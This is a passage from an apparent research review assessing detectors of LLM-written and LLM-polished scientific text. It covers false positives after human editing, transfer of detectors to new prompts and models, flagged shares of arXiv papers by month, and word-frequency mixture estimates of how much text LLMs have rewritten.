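| MAGE (trained) | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR (trained) | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ (zero-shot) | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Log-likelihood (word statistics) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The same edits lowered some detectors' scores and raised others'. Heavier editing changed scores more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes wording more predictable, which raises the scores of detectors that measure predictability. It is harder to predict how editing will change the scores of trained detectors.

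The absolute rates are a poor guide to how these detectors would perform in careful use. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same cut-off for all of them. With their conversion, the log-likelihood detector classifies a text as human only if a language model gives its words an average probability below about 0.7%. Ordinary English rarely scores that low, so the detector flags almost everything. When Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold on real human reviews, it flagged 0.2% of new human reviews instead of a quarter.

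The cut-off also affects the measured change in the share of texts flagged. Park and colleagues write that the difference between the two versions does not depend on the cut-off, but this is true only of the scores. A detector that already flags 99.6% of the originals has almost no room to get worse. Their paper also gives two sets of rates for the same years, with MAGE falling from 16.7% to 7.6% in one and from 21.9% to 8.9% in the other. The rates move in the same direction in both sets for every detector in the table above, so the main finding holds.

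For an author who writes in a second language, hiring an editor lowers the risk of a false alarm with some detectors and raises it with others, and the author usually doesn't know which detector a journal will use. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, would have flagged about 5,700 more of the 104,752 documents after editing than before.

The study includes no texts by native speakers, so it does not show that detectors treat these authors worse. It also leaves out commercial detectors and SnapJudge. The Grammarly test suggests that Pangram rarely flags corrected English, and *MixDetect* gave human revisions almost the same low scores as human drafts, but both tests used 100 texts or fewer. A much larger test would be easy to run on Park and colleagues' pairs from before ChatGPT, which contain polished human prose that a detector should not flag. Until someone does this, an editor's tracked changes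 are better evidence of how an author produced a manuscript than any detector's score.

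## Do detectors work on other prompts and newer models?

An editor can't choose the prompt or model used on a manuscript, so a detector is useful only if it also works on prompts and models that were not in its training data.

A new prompt or model changes only the machine-written passages in a test, so a threshold set on human text should keep roughly the same false-positive rate, but the detector will miss more rewritten passages. Huang and colleagues' results fit this. With thresholds set on arXiv passages, their detectors wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the human texts in four public datasets from other domains.

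A lower detection rate also makes each flag less reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 passages, if the detection rate fell from 65% to 20% on a newer model and the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, precision would fall from 88% to 69%.

### Other prompts

An early test of a change in prompt dealt with whole collections of abstracts rather than single passages. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated the share of abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten by counting words. For a single word, the estimate is

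share = (*f*_now / *f*_before − 1) / *r*

where *f*_before is how often the word occurred per abstract before ChatGPT, *f*_now is how often it occurs today, and *r* is the relative change when ChatGPT rewrites an abstract. In computer science abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised "significant" from 0.09 to 0.18 uses per abstract, so *r* is about 1. If the word had become 20% more common in published abstracts, the estimated share would be 20%.

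Geng and Trotta had GPT-3.5 rewrite 20,000 abstracts with the prompt "Revise the following sentences", then measured *r* for many words. They used another 10,000 abstracts to choose the words that gave the best estimates, and 10,000 more for testing. In the test, they mixed real and rewritten abstracts, varying the rewritten share from 0 to 50%.

Geng and Trotta then rewrote the test abstracts with a different prompt, "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper". Most estimates of the rewritten share were too high, although the errors remained small when the true share was low. They think the most likely cause is that the second prompt is more precise and so changes word frequencies more.

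If the second prompt made "significant" 150% more frequent, instead of the 100% that the formula assumes, the estimated share would be too high. For example, if GPT-3.5 had rewritten 20% of the abstracts with that prompt, the word would become 30% more common, and the formula would give a share of 30%. The error is proportional to the true share, so 4% would be estimated as 6%, and 40% as 60%. A lighter prompt, which raised the word's frequency by less than 100%, would make the estimate too low.

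The two prompts differ in several ways, so the test can't show which difference matters. "Rewrite" may simply invite more changes than "revise".

When a detector judges single passages, light rewriting should be harder to detect than heavy rewriting. The risk of failure is therefore greatest when authors ask the model to keep their wording, and the training corpora contain no such prompts.

Some evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' three-label text detector, which learned to recognise polished text from examples made with a single prompt. The table shows how often it detected a model's involvement in polished texts from several sources, at a false-positive rate of 0.005%. MIRAGE is a public detection benchmark covering general subjects.

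| Polished texts | Number | Labelled "polished" or "generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' own arXiv passages | 73,595 | 61.4% |
| Peer reviews, simpler set | 915 | 78.3% |
| Peer reviews, harder set | 1,887 | 48.4% |
| MIRAGE | 6,000 | 43.6% |
| Saha and Feizi's heavily polished texts | 1,179 | 33.4% |

The detector works on other prompts, but its detection rate varies more than twofold. The sources also differ in subject, length and rewriting model, so the prompt is only one possible reason for the variation.

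The two sets of peer reviews give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in the polishing models and prompts. SnapJudge recognised a model's involvement in 91% of the reviews in the simpler set and 45% in the harder one. The test can't show how much of this drop came from the prompts and how much from the models.

Two studies, by Cong and Zhu and by Geng and colleagues, found that models respond similarly to different prompts, so a new prompt probably matters less when the model stays the same. A detector trained on text from one of their prompts would probably recognise most text from the others, but neither study tested this.

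### Words that come and go

The words that models overuse change from one generation to the next. In Geng and colleagues' corpus, "delve" and "intricate", once considered typical of ChatGPT, are not typical of newer models.

Every model except GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, used "furthermore" much more often than the human authors did. In real arXiv abstracts, the word's frequency rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and has recently returned to near its earlier trend. Geng and colleagues suggest that more authors may now be using GPT-5 nano or similar models. Authors deleting the word would produce the same rise and fall.

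A word whose frequency reverses direction harms a detector more than one that goes out of use. "Together" became much rarer in arXiv abstracts and then rapidly more common, which Geng and colleagues attribute to older models avoiding the word and newer ones using it. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites could learn to treat "together" as a sign of human writing, and would then give a passage polished by a newer model a lower score for using the word. "This" also fell in frequency and then rose.

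Other words became typical of models only later. DeepSeek and GPT-5 models often put "via" and "beyond" in the titles they write, but these words did not become clearly more common than expected in real titles until 2025.

Some differences are more stable. Most of the models in Geng and colleagues' study use "the" and "of" less than people do, and both words have become rarer in arXiv abstracts. GPT-3.5 also reduced "is" from 2.01 to 1.73 uses per computer science abstract in Geng and Trotta's data. Differences that many models share should transfer better, but one fewer "is" in every three or four abstracts is too small a difference to help judge a single paragraph.

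These differences between models strongly affected Huang and colleagues' simplest word-based classifier, which was trained on text from all five leading commercial models and took text extracted from PDFs as input. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 58% of GPT-4.1's prose but only 12% of GPT-5.1's, 13% of o4-mini's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The models' age can't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same week of April 2025.

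### Are the models becoming more alike?

If different models wrote alike, a detector trained on one would work on the others. Geng and colleagues tested how distinguishable models are by training classifiers to identify which model had rewritten an abstract. They compared an older model from each of four families (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) with a newer one (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The table gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT, for abstracts rewritten with the long prompt.

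| Task | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among all four families | 78.6% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek or Claude | 93.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT or Claude | 95.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT or DeepSeek | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Gemini or Claude | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT or Gemini | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek or Gemini | 76.9% | 83.8% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the first row and 50% in the others. Accuracy on the four-family task fell with both prompts and all three classifier types in this comparison. Geng and colleagues suggest the models may be growing more alike.

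The results for pairs of models are less uniform. The newer DeepSeek and Claude models are much harder to tell apart from each other than the older ones, while GPT and Gemini are as easy to tell apart as before. DeepSeek and Gemini became easier to tell apart, again with both prompts and all three types of classifier. Differences of a few points mean little, because the published figures imply only about 180 test abstracts per model, and Geng and colleagues report the best result from several training settings.

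The newer rewrites also share more words with the original abstracts, so a detector has fewer replaced words to find. Geng and colleagues see this trend when they count shared words and phrases, but it is much less clear when they compare meaning with BERTScore, an embedding-based measure.

The high error rate on real abstracts mentioned earlier comes from Geng and colleagues' classifiers, which choose among seven labels: real abstracts, three GPT models, and the DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families. They wrongly assigned 16% to 31% of the real abstracts to a model, depending on the underlying language model. Judging from the published precision figures, they labeled only 2% to 5% of the rewritten abstracts as real. Using more rewriting models may explain part of the gap with Cong and Zhu's 7.75%, but Geng and colleagues also had far fewer abstracts per label.

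### Leaving one model out

Huang and colleagues tested transfer between models more directly. They left one of the fifteen models out of the training data and measured how many of that model's passages the detector caught. They did this separately for GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save computing time, they used a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters instead of 27 billion.

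All the machine passages in this test are generated, so the results don't directly describe polishing. The table gives the average detection rates for the four models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Proofs, all 15 models in training | Proofs, tested model left out | Prose, all 15 models in training | Prose, tested model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX source | 85.5% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 82.0% |
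| Extracted text | 75.4% | 66.9% | 84.9% | 80.8% |
| SnapJudge (image) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 80.6% |

The losses range from about 4 to 11 percentage points. They are larger for proofs than for prose, and the LaTeX detector has the largest loss on both, perhaps because of the differences in typesetting code described earlier.

The averages hide large differences between the four models. These are SnapJudge's results:

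| Model left out | Proofs, before → after | Prose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.3% → 94.4% | 89.3% → 89.3% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% → 77.5% | 95.0% → 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.6% → 85.9% | 72.6% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% → 66.8% | 81.8% → 75.2% |

SnapJudge performed no worse on GPT-5.1 when that model was left out of training, probably because other OpenAI models remained in the training data. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the only models from their companies, and leaving them out lowered performance by 7 to 12 points. A detector therefore seems to need examples from each family of models that authors use, but not necessarily from every model.

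### Models that came out later

Testing detectors on a model left out of training is easier than testing them on a model released later, because the fourteen remaining models include others from the same period. Huang and colleagues also ran the harder test, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while they were preparing their paper. They had each model generate 100 proofs and 100 prose passages for papers from 2021, and ran the full-size detectors on this text.

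The table compares the results with those for the five commercial models in the training data, all at a false-positive rate of 0.005%. "After" means after retraining with passages from both new models.

| Detector and passage type | Five models in training | GPT-6 Astra, before → after | Claude Opus 5.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, proofs | 82.4% | 39.5% → 78.9% | 42.9% → 68.4% |
| LaTeX, prose | 90.7% | 46.5% → 53.0% | 41.5% → 42.0% |
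| Text, proofs | 75.2% | 27.4% → 64.5% | 39.1% → 61.5% |
| Text, prose | 86.2% | 40.5% → 54.7% | 42.2% → 46.9% |
| SnapJudge, proofs | 78.2% | 19.9% → 75.3% | 42.7% → 59.4% |
| SnapJudge, prose | 85.6% | 22.1% → 64.2% | 27.1% → 60.4% |

Before retraining, the detectors missed more than half of the new models' passages in every row. With 100 passages per cell, each rate could be off by up to about 10 points, but the drops in detection are much larger. Pangram 4 did worse, labelling at most a quarter of the passages "AI" or "Mixed".

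Training on text from earlier models by the same company helped much less here. The training data included text from three commercial OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 5, yet SnapJudge caught only about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's passages and 27% of Claude Opus 5.5's prose. The test that leaves one model out of training therefore overestimates how well a detector will work on the next generation of models.

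On the two new models, the LaTeX detector did better than SnapJudge in three of the four comparisons and equally well in the fourth, reversing their earlier order. Huang and colleagues had suggested that SnapJudge transfers best because it relies on what remains visible on the page.

Huang and colleagues retrained the detectors after adding only 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of each detector's training data. Detection of proofs improved a great deal, but the LaTeX and text detectors barely improved on Claude Opus 5.5's prose. The largest gains were on GPT-6 Astra's passages, even though the training data included less than a third as many of them as of Claude Opus 5.5's.

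To keep a detector current, a developer would have to repeat this after every major release. In the meantime, a drop in the share of flagged papers could mean that authors had switched models rather than stopped using them.

### Evidence from outside scientific papers

Three studies of other kinds of text also found that transfer depends on the particular models. All three tested mainly generated text.

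*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) used essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. GPT models each wrote 400 essays on two GRE topics. For each model, Hao trained a detector on 300 of that model's essays and 100 human essays, then tested the detector on essays by all the models. The detectors used only the perplexity of the whole essay and of its sentences, as measured by GPT-2.

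Detectors trained on essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 or o3-mini detected essays by the other four models with an AUROC above 0.8, and often above 0.9. These detectors generally did poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5, but a detector trained on either of those two worked fairly well on the other. This may help explain why SnapJudge did no worse when Huang and colleagues left GPT-5.1 out of its training data, which still included o4-mini.

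One detector trained on essays by all the models detected each model's essays very well. Hao therefore recommends including every available model in the training data. The test had only 100 human essays, too few to measure a low false-positive rate, and used the same topics as the training data.

A detector can also fail because a new model's text lacks the property the detector measures. *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) presents a detector that measures how similar each sentence is to the others in a text. In four older collections, the similarity between neighbouring sentences varied more from one pair to the next in machine text than in human text. Park and Kim attribute this to models restating the topic and using stock transitions. They trained the detector on those collections and then tested it on text from three newer models.

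| Model | Machine texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14.8% | 0.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.66% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 0.66% |

Sentence similarity varied less in GPT-5's texts than in human ones, the opposite of the pattern used for detection. Adding GPT-5 texts to the training data helped but did not fully solve the problem.

Park and Kim also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 paraphrase human texts, and the detector flagged 88% of the paraphrases. They count these as false positives, but they would be correct detections for anyone looking for rewritten text. Judging from the published rates, this test included only about 50 human texts. The detector also wrongly flagged 25% of untouched news articles, and Park and Kim expect similar problems with academic papers because of their regular structure. The detector would need at least a new threshold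 before being used on papers.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 general-purpose language models whether texts were written by humans or machines, without training the models for the task. The texts included 1,000 by humans and 1,000 by each of the 15 models, so every model classified its own output and that of the 14 others.

The choice of detector mattered far more than the choice of generator. Detectors from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, because they labelled almost everything human. Detectors from 2026 were right 94% of the time. The average F1 score across all 15 detectors ranged only from 74% for the easiest generator to detect, Llama 3.3, to 64% for the hardest, Claude Opus 4.7. Models were not consistently better or worse at recognising their own texts.

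A better underlying model could therefore offset some of the difficulty of detecting newer generated text. But the human texts came from a public 2024 dataset, so the newest models may have seen some of them in training. The result also may not hold for lightly edited text, since Claude Haiku did poorly on Bsharat and colleagues' partly edited abstracts.

### The missing test

None of the studies described here trained a detector on GPT-3.5's rewrites and then ran it on passages polished by models from 2026. Such a test would matter because all the rewrites in Miletić and Falk's corpus and in Cong and Zhu's come from GPT-3.5.

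A first version would need no new data. Geng and colleagues' corpus already contains the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 and by later models. They trained their classifiers on several models at once, but they could train one on GPT-3.5 alone and test it on the rest. However, the corpus contains no models from 2026. A fuller experiment would have five steps:

1. Collect passages from papers that nobody has revised since 2021, and assign each paper entirely to training or testing.
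2. Have GPT-3.5 and several current models polish every passage with the same prompts, including one that asks the model to keep the author's wording.
3. Train one detector on GPT-3.5's versions and another, of the same design, on each newer model's versions.
4. Set each detector's threshold on separate human passages, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and leave it unchanged for all the tests.
5. Report the detection rate for each combination of model and prompt, and for each degree of editing.

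The GPT-3.5 detector could miss a newer model's rewrites because its training data is outdated or because the newer model leaves fewer traces. The detectors trained on the newer models are needed to separate these causes. For example, if the GPT-3.5 detector caught 60% of GPT-3.5's rewrites but only 20% of a newer model's, and the detector trained on the newer model caught 30%, outdated training data would account for 10 of the 40 points lost. The other 30 would come from the newer model leaving fewer traces, perhaps because it changed less, and retraining would not recover them.

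With 2,000 test passages per combination, a measured rate of 50% would be accurate to within about 2 points. The GPT-3.5 detector would probably lose more performance than Huang and colleagues' detectors did on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because it would be trained on text from only one model and theirs were trained on text from 15.

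## What do the detectors find in real papers?

Papers published since ChatGPT's release aren't labeled to show which passages an LLM rewrote, so researchers can't measure a detector's detection rate or false-positive rate on them. They can still check how often the detector flags papers from before ChatGPT, where any flag is a false positive.

### The check on old papers

Huang and colleagues sampled arXiv papers containing a theorem proof from every month between January 2018 and August 2026, except for 2020, which supplied most of their training data. They took one proof and one paragraph of prose from each paper, then ran the two-label LaTeX version of their detector with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

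In the papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021, the detector flagged 0.008% of the proofs and 0.003% of the prose paragraphs. That is roughly three proofs and one paragraph out of about 36,000 of each, since the sample has about 1,000 papers a month for those years.

The check is a little easier to pass than it looks, because Huang and colleagues set the threshold on passages from 2018 to 2020 and their training data include papers from 2019. The papers from 2021 are a cleaner test, and there the share rounds to 0.0% in every field. For 2022, which includes ChatGPT's first month, it rounds to 0.1% for prose in computer science and in the fields outside mathematics, or at most a handful of paragraphs.

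Old papers may also be easier for the detector than new ones, because its language model was probably trained on many of them. The model came out in February 2026, so it can't have been trained on papers from that August, and the detector may wrongly flag more human passages in new papers. People's own writing has also changed since 2021.

Even a perfect result on old papers leaves the detection rate unknown. This affects the estimates by Cong and Zhu, who correct for false alarms by subtracting the share of abstracts that their classifiers flagged before ChatGPT. The share of abstracts a detector flags is

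flagged share = (1 − *s*)*f* + *s r*

where *s* is the share that LLMs rewrote, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the detection rate. Subtracting *f* leaves *s*(*r* − *f*), which is smaller than *s*.

In Cong and Zhu's test, *r* was 99.2% and *f* was 7.75%, so the correction is minor. Their estimate of 22% for computer science abstracts at the end of 2023 would become 22 / 0.915, or 24%. But they measured *r* on unedited replies from GPT-3.5. If the classifiers caught only 60% of the abstracts that authors had revised with an LLM, perhaps because some used GPT-4 or reworked the reply, the same 22 points would imply that LLMs had revised 42% of abstracts. Old abstracts can be used to estimate *f* but not *r*.

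### AI text on arXiv, month by month

The table gives the share of passages that Huang and colleagues' detector flagged in selected months.

| Month | Mathematics, prose | Mathematics, proofs | Computer science, prose | Computer science, proofs | Other fields, prose | Other fields, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| December 2023 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
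| December 2024 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 35.0% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 18.0% |
| August 2026 | 23.1% | 17.6% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 40.7% | 37.5% |

These are shares of passages. Huang and colleagues drew only one prose paragraph from each paper, so the share of papers with at least one such paragraph must be higher. The sample contains only papers with proofs, so the computer science column covers theoretical work but not, for example, most papers on applied machine learning.

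Mathematicians took up LLMs later than other researchers, and LLM use in their proofs lags behind use in their prose. Part of that lag comes from the detector, which at this threshold caught 85% of the proofs and 92% of the prose that the five commercial models generated. Dividing the August 2026 figures by those rates gives 21% for proofs and 25% for prose, which narrows the gap from 5.5 points to a little over 4. The detector flags proofs whose wording resembles LLM output, so it can't show who found the argument.

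The real shares could be much larger than 25%. At a slightly stricter threshold, the same detector caught only 42% to 47% of the prose by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If every mathematician who used an LLM in August 2026 had used models as hard to detect as these, the flagged 23.1% would correspond to about half of all prose paragraphs. Mathematicians probably used a mixture of older and newer models that month, which would put the true share between 23.1% and about half.

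In computer science, the flagged share of prose peaked at 47.6% in May 2026 and fell to 40.8% by August. Each of these months has at least 1,300 papers, so the drop is too large to be chance. It seems more likely that computer scientists moved to models the detector had not been trained on than that they began to use LLMs less. Conference deadlines can also change the mix of papers.

### Why so few passages look polished

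Huang and colleagues ran the three-label version of the detector on about 811,000 windows of LaTeX source and 363,000 windows of extracted text from arXiv papers. It labeled at most 1.1% of the windows as polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as generated. This surprised them, because people usually assume that scientists use LLMs mostly for polishing. They concluded that authors now commonly go beyond polishing.

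The flagged windows score far from the boundary between "generated" and "polished". For windows from arXiv papers of 2025 and 2026, the median difference between the detector's scores for "generated" and "polished" was +13.0, which means that the detector rates "generated" as about 440,000 times as likely as "polished". For the five collections of artificially polished text that Huang and colleagues tested, the median difference ran from −10.0 to −12.4, which strongly favours "polished".

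The polished label is rare and the generated label is common, probably for different reasons.

Light polishing can explain why the polished label is so rare. A window gets that label only if it first passes the strict threshold for human text. The text version of the detector correctly labels 65% of Huang and colleagues' own polished prose, so if authors polished in that way, a labelled share of 1.1% would mean they had polished about 1.7% of windows. About a third of Saha and Feizi's heavily polished texts pass the threshold, which would imply 3.3%. But the two-label text detector flagged only 3% of Saha and Feizi's most lightly polished texts. If the three-label version is about equally insensitive, authors could have lightly polished more than a third of all windows without the labelled share exceeding 1.1%.

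Light polishing would not account for the windows labelled "generated", because it doesn't reach the threshold. Ordinary polishing doesn't explain them either. In the harder set of peer reviews, the text version labelled 2.3% of the polished reviews "generated". If authors had polished every arXiv window in the same way, the share labelled "generated" would still be far below 31%. Newer models such as GPT-5 polished the reviews in that set, so a switch from GPT-3.5 to newer models is unlikely to explain the 31%, although nobody has run this test with 2026 models.

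More thorough help from a model is a more likely explanation for the flagged passages. In Huang and colleagues' test set of edited prose, the two-label text detector flagged 4% of the passages that models had rewritten one sentence at a time, 13% of those rewritten as a whole, and 96% of those where the model wrote new sentences from an outline of a person's claims in their original order.

An author who types rough notes and asks a model for a paragraph is doing much the same thing. Translation and repeated polishing are similar, so the detector may well classify all of these as generated. Huang and colleagues are therefore probably right that authors go beyond polishing, if this means that models choose most of the words, but their result doesn't show that models supply the content.

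They could make a small start on separating these cases by running the detector on their own paper, since they know which passages models polished, translated or generated.

### Estimating a share from word counts

Researchers who want to know how much text LLMs have rewritten don't have to judge any single passage. They can treat a collection of papers as a mixture. If LLMs rewrote a share *s* of the text, then for any word

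observed rate = (1 − *s*) × human rate + *s* × rewritten rate

and so

*s* = (observed rate − human rate) / (rewritten rate − human rate).

Geng and Trotta used a rearranged form of this formula to estimate ChatGPT's share of abstracts. The human rate comes from papers published before ChatGPT, and matched pairs show how much rewriting changes that rate.

Miletić and Falk publish all the rates needed to try this, although they don't make the calculation themselves. What follows is only an illustration of how the method behaves. For "utilize" it has three steps:

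1. The word occurred 222.1 times per million in language-processing papers from 2020 to 2022, and 454.0 times in papers from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.
2. In the matched pairs, GPT-3.5 raised it from 257.1 to 1,905.7, a factor of 7.41. If the model had rewritten all the papers, the rate would have been about 222.1 × 7.41, or 1,646.
3. The share is therefore (454.0 − 222.1) / (1,646 − 222.1), or 16%.

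The table adds two more words.

| Word | Papers, 2020–2022 | Papers, mid-2023 to 2024 | Expected if GPT-3.5 had rewritten everything | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilize | 222.1 | 454.0 | 1,646 | 16% |
| enhance | 126.9 | 403.2 | 838 | 39% |
| comprehensive | 51.5 | 175.7 | 188 | 91% |

All three words should give the same share because the papers are the same, but their estimates differ by more than chance can explain. Allowing for uncertainty in each word's growth factor, the estimates are 13% to 20% for "utilize", 30% to 50% for "enhance", and about 60% to over 100% for "comprehensive", and none of these ranges overlap. The range for "comprehensive" is wide because the word occurs only about 51 times in the original paragraphs of the matched pairs.

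Part of the problem is that the pairs come mostly from introductions, while the papers include methods, results and appendices. "Comprehensive" was twice as common in the original introductions as in the papers as a whole. The calculation above assumes that rewriting multiplies a word's rate by the same factor everywhere. Putting the rates from the pairs straight into the formula instead, as if whole papers were written like introductions, gives estimates of 12%, 19% and 26%. These are closer together, but the assumption behind them is no better.

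GPT-3.5 is also the wrong model for some of the papers from 2024. If newer models use "comprehensive" more than GPT-3.5 did, the formula will count the extra uses as extra rewritten text. Topics also affect the estimate, since a field that publishes more benchmarks may use the word more often. Authors who have learned to distrust "utilize" can delete it, which would lower the estimate based on that word.

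Words that become less common after rewriting can also be used to estimate the share of rewritten text. "Thus" fell from 451.1 to 364.2 per million in the papers, while GPT-3.5 cut its frequency to about a fifth of the original in the matched pairs, which gives an estimated share of 24%. No single word is reliable, so researchers combine many.

### Combining many words

The simplest way to combine words is least squares, which chooses the share *s* that minimizes the sum of squared errors in the words' predicted growth. For the three words in the table, the best share is 32%. At that share, "utilize" should have become 3.0 times as common in the papers, but it became only 2.0 times as common. "Comprehensive" should have become 1.8 times as common, but it became 3.4 times as common. One model with one set of prompts evidently can't reproduce the change in these papers at any share.

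Geng and colleagues therefore allowed for text from several models and prompts. They divided each word's rate in a given month's arXiv abstracts by the rate predicted from the 2015 to 2021 trend. They then fitted a mixture of human text and text from each combination of model and prompt to these ratios, requiring the shares to be nonnegative and add up to 1. One version used 2,741 common words, and another used 126 stopwords such as "the" and "of".

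The estimated LLM share was close to zero before October 2022, as expected. After that, the share resembling GPT-3.5's output rose and later fell, which is consistent with authors switching to other models. The estimates based on stopwords fluctuated more, and Geng and colleagues think this is because different models use stopwords in similar ways.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the total. If two models change every word by nearly the same factor, the calculation can move text from one to the other and fit the data almost as well. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between models could make the estimates less accurate. The method also depends on a straight line fitted to the years up to 2021 and extended to early 2026. It gives every word's ratio the same weight, so a few words with very large changes can dominate the result. Their figures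 are probably most useful for seeing when the mixture changed.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), work with sentences. They estimate the probability that each word in the vocabulary appears in a human sentence, and the probability that it appears in an LLM sentence. From these they compute how likely a whole sentence is under each kind of authorship, treating the words as independent of one another. The estimated share α is the value that makes the observed collection of sentences most probable:

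maximise Σ log((1 − α) *P*(sentence) + α *Q*(sentence))

where *P* is the probability of the sentence under human writing and *Q* its probability under LLM writing. With a single word the result reduces to the mixture formula. If "crucial" appeared in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 2% of the sentences in a collection, α would be 25%. Most sentences are too ambiguous to classify, but thousands of them together can still pin down the share.

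Liang and colleagues made their LLM sentences by having a model summarise a human paragraph as an outline and then write a full paragraph from the outline, rather than by polishing the original. Huang and colleagues' detector responded strongly to text made in a similar way. Liang and colleagues say they aim to detect text that an LLM has substantially modified, beyond corrections of spelling and grammar. When they had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts in each of several fields, the estimated share of LLM-modified text rose by only about one percentage point, so their method misses almost all light editing.

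To test the method, the researchers mixed human and LLM sentences in known proportions from 0% to 25%, using papers from January to November 2022. Every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They also ran the method on real abstracts from November 2022, where the LLM share should be near zero, and got estimates of 2.4% for computer science, 2.5% for mathematics and 3.4% for a group of *Nature* journals. They report that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones.

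Counting the sentences that an ordinary detector flags works much worse. In the doctoral dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) reports testing three existing detectors on the same kind of mixture. RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was. Deepfake's estimates rose with the true share but were still far off, which Liang suggests may be because it was trained on general web text.

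### Do the estimates agree?

The estimates come from different kinds of text and different months, and they don't count the same thing.

| Source | Text | Date | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and Zhu | Abstracts | End of 2023 | 22% | 3.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% | 7.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in introductions | September 2024 | 19.6% | 4.1% |
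| Huang and colleagues | Prose paragraphs, papers with proofs | December 2023 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Prose paragraphs, papers with proofs | September 2024 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Prose paragraphs, papers with proofs | August 2026 | 40.8% | 23.1% |

Cong and Zhu's figure for computer science is close to Liang and colleagues' figure for nine months later, partly by coincidence. Cong and Zhu count abstracts, while Liang and colleagues count sentences. If authors had an LLM rewrite only half the sentences in each abstract they gave it, 22.5% of sentences would mean that 45% of abstracts contained some LLM text. Cong and Zhu also subtract their baseline, while the table gives Liang and colleagues' estimates unadjusted. Subtracting the 2.5% from November 2022 would cut Liang and colleagues' estimate for mathematics abstracts by a third.

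Huang and colleagues report far lower figures for the same dates. At the end of 2023, their detector flagged 0.7% of computer science paragraphs, about a thirtieth of Cong and Zhu's share. Much of the gap comes from the threshold. Cong and Zhu's classifiers flag human abstracts hundreds of times as often and are sensitive enough to detect LLM revisions, while Huang and colleagues' two-label detector misses most polished paragraphs. Its training data also included no GPT-3.5 text, their papers are more theoretical, and their paragraphs come from the body of the paper, where authors may use LLMs less than in abstracts.

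If these differences are mainly about polishing, the figures suggest that authors changed how they use LLMs. In 2023 they would mostly have used them to revise abstracts, a kind of editing that Cong and Zhu's classifiers could detect and Huang and colleagues' detector could not. By 2026 they would have been using them to write many paragraphs from notes or drafts in another language. The evidence is indirect, because no one has run the same detector, at the same threshold, on the same kind of text for both years and checked how well it catches each year's models.

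Cong and Zhu write that the share of revised abstracts across all fields rose from 0.47% in January 2023 to 13.8% in December. They call this a 740-fold increase, but it is about 29-fold. Even the 29-fold figure is unreliable, because the January share is what remains after subtracting a much larger error rate. If that error rate had been 0.2 points higher, the January share would have been 0.27% and the rise about 50-fold. The increase in percentage points, a little over 13, would hardly change.

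An estimate of the share of LLM-written text would be too low if it were based on Pangram's own labels, most of all in mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' tests, those labels missed most generated proofs and most passages by the newest models. Huang and colleagues cite Elazar and Antoniak, who compared review papers with other arXiv papers in January 2026, as an example of researchers making estimates with Pangram.

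### Which sections and which authors

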